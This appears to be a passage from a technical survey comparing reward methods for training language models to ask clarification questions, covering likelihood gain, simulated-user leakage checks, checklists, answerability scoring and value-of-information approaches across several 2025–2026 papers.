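*LexPilot* (2026), a test of how well language models advise people on Chinese civil law, checks its simulated clients more systematically. For each case, two legal experts write one question that requests a hidden fact directly, one that requests it in everyday language, and one that only mentions the relevant legal topic. In a fourth test, the researchers remove the fact from the client's prompt and repeat the direct question to see whether the client invents an answer. The experts judge whether each reply reveals more than it should. Questions that only mentioned a topic rarely drew out hidden facts. The same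 four tests would work for a clarification simulator, and the fourth would catch inventions such as Zara's trouble with explaining ideas simply.

Instructions alone may not stop a simulated user from revealing too much. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), researchers told Qwen 3.5 9B to reveal its goal gradually in each of 100 booking tasks, but it scored only 1.30 for how well it paced the information in its opening message. When they changed the model's internal activations to make it write more like a user, the score rose to 3.08, largely because the model stopped stating its whole goal at the start.

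### Checking for copying

The check that takes the least compute doesn't use a language model. Software can find the longest string that a reply shares with the reference text and flag the reply if that string is more than a few words long. This would have flagged the gift card number in the sneaker reply, but it might have missed the description of the shoes, because its words appear in a different order. Counting shared words would catch that too.

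*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) offers another way to flag replies. Its simulated user labels each reply with the most sensitive kind of information the reply contains, and the top level on one of the labeling scales is the full objective, word for word. A training system could discard replies with that label. But the same model writes both the reply and the label, so any leaks it fails to detect would go unlabeled.

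Rescoring a paraphrase would measure the effect of wording directly. A second model rewrites the user's reply in different words, keeping the same facts, and the scoring model computes the gain for both versions. If a question's reward is much lower with the paraphrase, much of the original reward came from wording. Deng and colleagues' training would need up to 128 rewrites and as many extra scoring passes per step, so checking a sample may be more practical. The rewriting model may drop or add a fact. Identifiers have to stay unchanged, so the check works best for ordinary preferences.

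The wrong-persona control that Andukuri and colleagues used doesn't help here. A customer with a different goal would give a different card number, so the true number would remain unlikely. The difference between the right and wrong customers would then include all the reward for copying.

### Reducing the reward for copying

Ignoring every word of the reference text that also appears in the reply would reduce the reward too much. In the sneaker case, it would remove both the shoes and the gift card, leaving mostly the customer's name, postcode and order number. The payment question would get almost no reward, although it obtained the number the agent needed.

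A gentler option is to average the gain over the tokens of each fact, so that long facts don't count for more. In the invented example, this reduces the card number's gain from 16.05 to 2.29 nats, while the choice of an exchange still gets 0.67. CIGAsk's clip at 2.0 nats has a similar effect, but it was designed for much shorter reference texts, and with a 60-token goal many good questions would reach the limit.

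Keeping the scored text away from the simulated user addresses the cause of the repeated wording. In Deng and colleagues' set-up, the software could give the simulated user a plain list of facts while a different model wrote the scored goal in its own words. For ordinary words, the second term in the formula for meaning and wording would then shrink towards zero. This separation wouldn't help with identifiers, which are the same in any wording.

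Some simulators rely on instructions instead. The user in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) knows the true interpretation of the question, and its prompt tells it to answer without revealing that interpretation. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which tests personal assistants over long periods, keeps the user's preferences out of the simulator's prompt altogether. The simulated user works from a fixed list of tasks and gives extra information only through answers written in advance. This would prevent most copying in clarification training, but someone would have to anticipate the questions and write the answers.

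Tests with people would show whether copying the reference's wording matters outside the simulation. Zhang, Bao and colleagues call their results with a cooperative simulated user a likely upper bound. A test could show participants a goal in pictures, such as the shoes they own, the shoes they want and a gift card, so that they have no text to repeat. They would answer the same questions as the simulated user, and the scoring model would compute the gain in likelihood for both sets of replies. If the human replies led to a different ranking of the questions, the training would be rewarding the wrong questions.

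## Likelihood gain compared with other ways to reward a question

The likelihood gain rewards a question as soon as the user replies. An alternative is to wait for the assistant's final answer and reward the question if that answer is good.

Rewarding a question only after the final answer is marked right or wrong makes the reward noisier. Suppose the assistant finds the right answer 90% of the time after a good question and 50% of the time after a useless one. If we sample one final answer after each question, the good question scores higher 45% of the time, the two tie 50% of the time, and the useless one scores higher 5% of the time. With a well-calibrated scoring model, the likelihood gain is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 nats for the good question and zero for the useless one, without sampling any answers. The likelihood gain also rewards partial progress. If an answer needs three missing details,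 a question that obtains one of them may still leave the answer wrong, in which case a right-or-wrong mark would give it no credit.

A score on the finished answer can give equal credit to a pesto recipe and an aubergine recipe, and it depends on whether the assistant can use the reply. It doesn't need a reference text if something else, such as a program's tests, can check the result. But it can take a lot of computing. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, rejected it for software repair because every candidate set of questions would require a full run of the repair agent, with up to 30 steps of thousands of tokens each. The likelihood gain needs one simulated reply and one or two forward passes per question.

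### Preferences from simulated later turns

Zhang, Knox and Choi score finished answers, which are short in their setting. They use search queries that several annotators answered differently, and treat each answer as belonging to a different user. For every candidate question, a simulator replies as each user and a model answers each reply. The question's score is the share of users who get exactly the answer they expected. A direct answer is scored the same way and is preferred in a tie. The candidates are ranked by score, and the rankings are used as preferences in training.

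If a query has four expected answers, a direct answer can satisfy one user in four, while a question that separates all four could score 1. Averaging over users also avoids rewarding "Is it pesto?" just because the simulated user happened to want pesto.

Compared with preferences based on a single turn, this method improved F1 by 4 to 5% for three base models. A version that could also answer directly was 3% more accurate at judging when to ask. All the questioners used the same answering model, so the F1 differences come from the questions.

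The method needs several annotated answers per query and a reliable way to match generated answers to them. Exact matching would not work for a recipe, for example. Ambiguous queries in the test set have 3.7 answers on average, so scoring one question takes about four simulated replies and four generated answers.

### Checklists of missing details

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) replaces the reference text with a checklist. A language model removes or blurs details in a question that has a known answer, and lists what it removed. During training, a frozen 30-billion-parameter judge compares the questioner's output with this checklist.

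| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last turn | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| | Asks about some of the items | 0.8 |
| | Asks about every item | 1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| | Asks another question | −2.0 |

The judge grades the question rather than the reply, so a simulated user can't inflate the reward by repeating the hidden text. A checklist can also cover things other than missing information. A second version lists the user's false claims that the assistant should correct.

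However, the scale is coarse. If six details are missing, a question about one gets the same reward as a question about five, and a question about all six gets the highest reward. The formula also doesn't account for what earlier questions covered, so a repeated question could get 0.8 again, whereas a likelihood gain would give it almost no reward.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model and tested it on 400 questions with missing details. Its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and the share of conversations in which it obtained every missing detail before answering rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. But better questions may not explain all of the gain in accuracy, because the same training also raised accuracy from 65.3% to 93.6% on complete medical exam questions, where there was nothing to ask. A related model trained on false claims reached 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. A quarter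 of the 400 test questions come from the same medical exam. The judge that supplied the training rewards also graded the tests, although checks with other judges suggested that its grades for final answers were stable.

Every training request was missing some information, so the reward never favoured answering at once. On clear tasks from another benchmark, the model answered directly 62.5% of the time, down from 100% before training. The published rates for these tasks are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight tasks.

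Li and colleagues object that writing a checklist for every training case doesn't scale, but Zhao and colleagues generate their checklists automatically. CIGAsk also needs a lot of information about each case, including the intended question, the correct answer and an ambiguity label.

### Relevance and answerability in software issues

Vijayvargiya and colleagues first measured which kinds of missing information most reduce a repair agent's success. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests whose fixes can be checked with tests. GPT-5 rewrote these issues to leave out certain kinds of information, and across 700 rewritten issues the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. A Shapley analysis, which divides an outcome among the factors behind it, attributed the largest share to error messages and similar evidence of the failure. The uncertainty ranges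 overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

They then trained an 8B model, CLARITI, to write a set of questions for each issue. The reward is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer
- the share that are neither generic nor repetitive
- the share that the full issue answers
- the average importance of the kinds of information requested, based on the Shapley analysis.

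A set of questions that fails one stage gets no credit for the later ones. The judge model needs only the questions and the two versions of the issue, so training requires no simulated replies. But the whole set shares one reward, and the importance weights are the same for every issue, so a question about the software version gets the same credit whether or not the version causes the bug. A likelihood gain would depend on the particular issue, but it would also give extra weight to long error logs.

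The reward also shares a weakness with single reference texts. A question could prompt a real user to run a command and report something new, but it would count as unanswerable if the result wasn't in the full issue.

| Questions written by | Success rate | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
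| CLARITI, trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI, trained without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| Nobody, but the agent sees the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three of the 250 test issues, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Its questions recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information.

The ablations are harder to interpret. Both reduced versions of CLARITI asked about 0.85 answerable questions per issue, yet their success rates differ by 7.6 points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. But GPT-5 asked more unanswerable questions per issue than any version of CLARITI and did nearly as well as the best one.

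The argument for the importance score also rests on inconsistent figures. According to the paper's text, issues most often lack a description of the expected behaviour (65%), while 33% lack error information, but the table gives these two figures the other way round. If the table is right, the most useful information is also the most often missing, and the mismatch that the score was meant to correct mostly disappears.

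### Counting facts and looking ahead

Zhang, Bao and colleagues reward a question with a capped count of the new hidden facts in the user's reply, plus the average outcome of sampled paths that continue from the question. The outcome is the final answer's coverage of the user's needs, measured by F1, minus a penalty for each turn. The paths come from a map of possible dialogues built before training. To build the map, a strong language model proposes several questions at each point in a conversation, a simulated user answers them, and the software records which facts came out and merges conversations that have revealed the same facts.

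Removing one part of the reward at a time shows what each part contributes. The figures below are first for queries with a vague goal, then for queries that also lack details.

| Reward | Coverage F1 of the final answer | Facts recovered per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.64, 0.67 | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Fact count only | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.74, 0.84 |
| Outcome only | 0.60, 0.66 | 0.68, 0.85 |

The fact count is the part most like a likelihood gain, since it depends only on what the reply reveals. Used alone, it kept questions efficient but led to worse final answers. The differences are small, and each comes from one benchmark with 250 queries of each kind.

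Training raised the share of the vaguest queries on which Qwen3.5-27B asked a question from 2.0% to 91.2%, and the trained model asked on only 5.2% of complete queries. This restraint more likely comes from the training examples than from the comparison within groups, because a version that simply imitated the best conversations asked on 6.4% of complete queries. Zhang, Bao and colleagues credit the comparison, which they say suppresses asking when no question reveals much. But their formula weights each example by $\exp(\hat{A}/\beta)$, where $\hat{A}$ is the group-relative advantage and $\beta$ is a constant. If all the questions are equally useless, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so the model still learns to imitate them.

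The model that proposes the questions can see the hidden facts, so a question could name the right option before the user has mentioned it. A questioner that imitates such questions without seeing the facts would learn to guess. Deng and colleagues avoid this because their questioner writes its own questions during training.

The method needs a complete request and a list of its facts for every case. Zhang, Bao and colleagues started with over 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930. The simulation runs once, before training, so training needs no simulated user.

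### Weighing the benefit against the cost

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use no training at all. Their method, REVOIR, estimates a question's worth during the conversation, much as the older value formulas do. It asks only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of acting after the reply}] - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{reply}) > \text{value of acting now}$$

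where $C$ is the cost to the user. The assistant keeps several guesses about what the user wants, each with a weight. For each candidate question, it simulates replies based on those guesses, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and estimates how well that answer would serve the user. This requires no known answer, but if all the guesses are wrong, the estimate describes the wrong user.

The penalty depends on length. In the main question-answering test, there was no penalty for up to 100 words from the assistant and 50 from the user, and the penalty then rose steadily to 1 at twice those lengths. Answer quality is also scored from 0 to 1, so the penalty for a 200-word question would equal the score for a perfect answer.

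Nguyen-Hien and colleagues considered weighting the guesses by log-probability, but they note that log-probabilities often change with typos and text length, so they ask a language model for a score instead.

They also built a version of REVOIR that maximises expected information gain instead of the answer's expected quality. These two objectives can favour different questions. For example, someone who wants a pasta recipe may be cooking for a partner or a flatmate. If both are equally likely, asking which would reveal 0.69 nats, but the same recipe might suit either. They tested both versions on ambiguous search queries with the same language models. When the assistant's first answer was final, the information-gain version was about as accurate as REVOIR or slightly better. But with GPT-5.4-mini, it and another uncertainty-based method asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.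 Information gain seems to be good for finding useful questions but worse for deciding when to stop asking. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was more accurate than the information-gain version and relied more on those corrections.

REVOIR has to do this work in every conversation, whereas a trained questioner only has to write its question. If REVOIR tried five questions on five guesses, it would simulate 25 replies and draft an answer after each one before asking the user anything.

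Likelihood-based training could adopt the per-question penalty without the simulation. In the sneaker case, a useless confirmation changed the goal's likelihood by 0.054 nats per token. A penalty of 0.1 per question would make such an exchange score lower than not asking, whether the scoring model's error raised or lowered the likelihood.

### The rewards side by side

| Reward | Where the credit goes | Cost of scoring | Must be known beforehand | Effect of wording |
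|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gain | Each question, on a continuous scale | One reply and one or two forward passes | Goal, gold response or short answer | Replies that repeat the reference earn more |
| Later-turn preferences, by Zhang, Knox and Choi | A question ranked against other responses | One reply and one answer per simulated user | Several users' answers | The final answer must match exactly |
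| Checklist, by Zhao and colleagues | Each question, at one of three levels | One judgement | Missing details and the correct answer | The judge must recognise what the question asks for |
| Relevance and answerability, by Vijayvargiya and colleagues | A whole set of questions | Judgements in up to four stages | The full issue | The judge must classify each question correctly |
| Facts and outcomes, by Zhang, Bao and colleagues | Each question | Replies and sampled paths, once before training | The list of facts | Software must recognise facts in the reply |
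| Value minus cost, by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Each question, before asking | Many replies and answers in every conversation | Nothing | Long questions and replies cost more |

Methods that use a judge are less sensitive to the reply's exact wording, but they depend on the judge's interpretation. A likelihood gain can reward a useful reply that nobody thought to put on a checklist, if the reply makes the reference text easier to predict.

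### Answering after the clarification

A reward based only on the user's reply doesn't measure how well the assistant then uses that reply. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, tested how well models do this on PACIFIC, the set of financial questions that CIGAsk also uses. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on its dialogues, without reinforcement learning. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous queries. Afterwards, Llama correctly chose to ask on 68% of them and Qwen on 71%. In those cases, however, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time, respectively.

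Su and Healey conclude that the main bottleneck is interpreting the user's reply, but their measurement can't fully separate misinterpreted replies from wrong questions. The simulated user gives the missing information only if the model's question matches the dataset's question in meaning, and otherwise returns "irrelevant". Qwen's 18% could mean that 40% of its questions matched and 45% of the answers after those were right, or that every question matched and 18% of the answers were right. They acknowledge that wrong questions contribute, and counting the matches would show how much.

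STaR-GATE gives cleaner evidence that using the replies matters, because its win rate fell from 72% to 57% when the original model wrote the answers.

Suppose a questioner obtains the missing fact half the time, and the assistant answers correctly 30% of the time with that fact and never without it. The overall success rate is then 15%. Raising the questioner's rate to 80% brings success to 24%, while raising the assistant's rate to 80% brings it to 40%. Rewarding questions by likelihood gain can produce only the first improvement.

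This matters most when the questioner is a separate model, as in Deng and colleagues' work, because training it leaves the agent unchanged. CIGAsk also rewards the final answer, so the model that asks the questions also learns to use the replies. Its F1 of 0.768 after asking can't be compared directly with the 18%, because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers and most of CIGAsk's questions were probably about clear queries.

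### Which comparisons use the same models and tests

Zhang, Knox and Choi directly compared both kinds of preferences on the same base models, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did the same with value and information gain. The ablations by Vijayvargiya and colleagues and by Zhang, Bao and colleagues change one part of a reward at a time. The closest test of the likelihood gain against a different kind of reward comes from Deng and colleagues, who also trained a version on a judge's marks. That version tied with the likelihood-gain version on retail tasks and did worse on airline tasks.

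Comparisons across papers are weaker evidence. Li and colleagues report an F1 of 0.795 for CIGAsk on PACIFIC, against 0.726 for SGP, the method in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, and 0.681 for ACT, which trains on preferences between asking and answering. They present the outside figures only as context because the starting models and tests differ. When they retrained CIGAsk from the same starting models, its lead shrank to 0.774 against 0.726 for SGP and 0.709 against 0.681 for ACT. The SGP-Oracle variant scored 0.787, higher than CIGAsk from the same starting model. SGP's figures also come from a test set in which half the queries are ambiguous, compared with about 16% in PACIFIC as a whole.

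One comparison of STaR-GATE and REVOIR uses ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant cooks in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users, and 49.5% without them. Both scores were higher than those of all the fine-tuned models, including STaR-GATE and the best of them, which reached 44%. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the baseline results from the paper that introduced ADAPT. REVOIR also asked all its questions before it started cooking, while the other models could ask along the way, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider a disadvantage for REVOIR.
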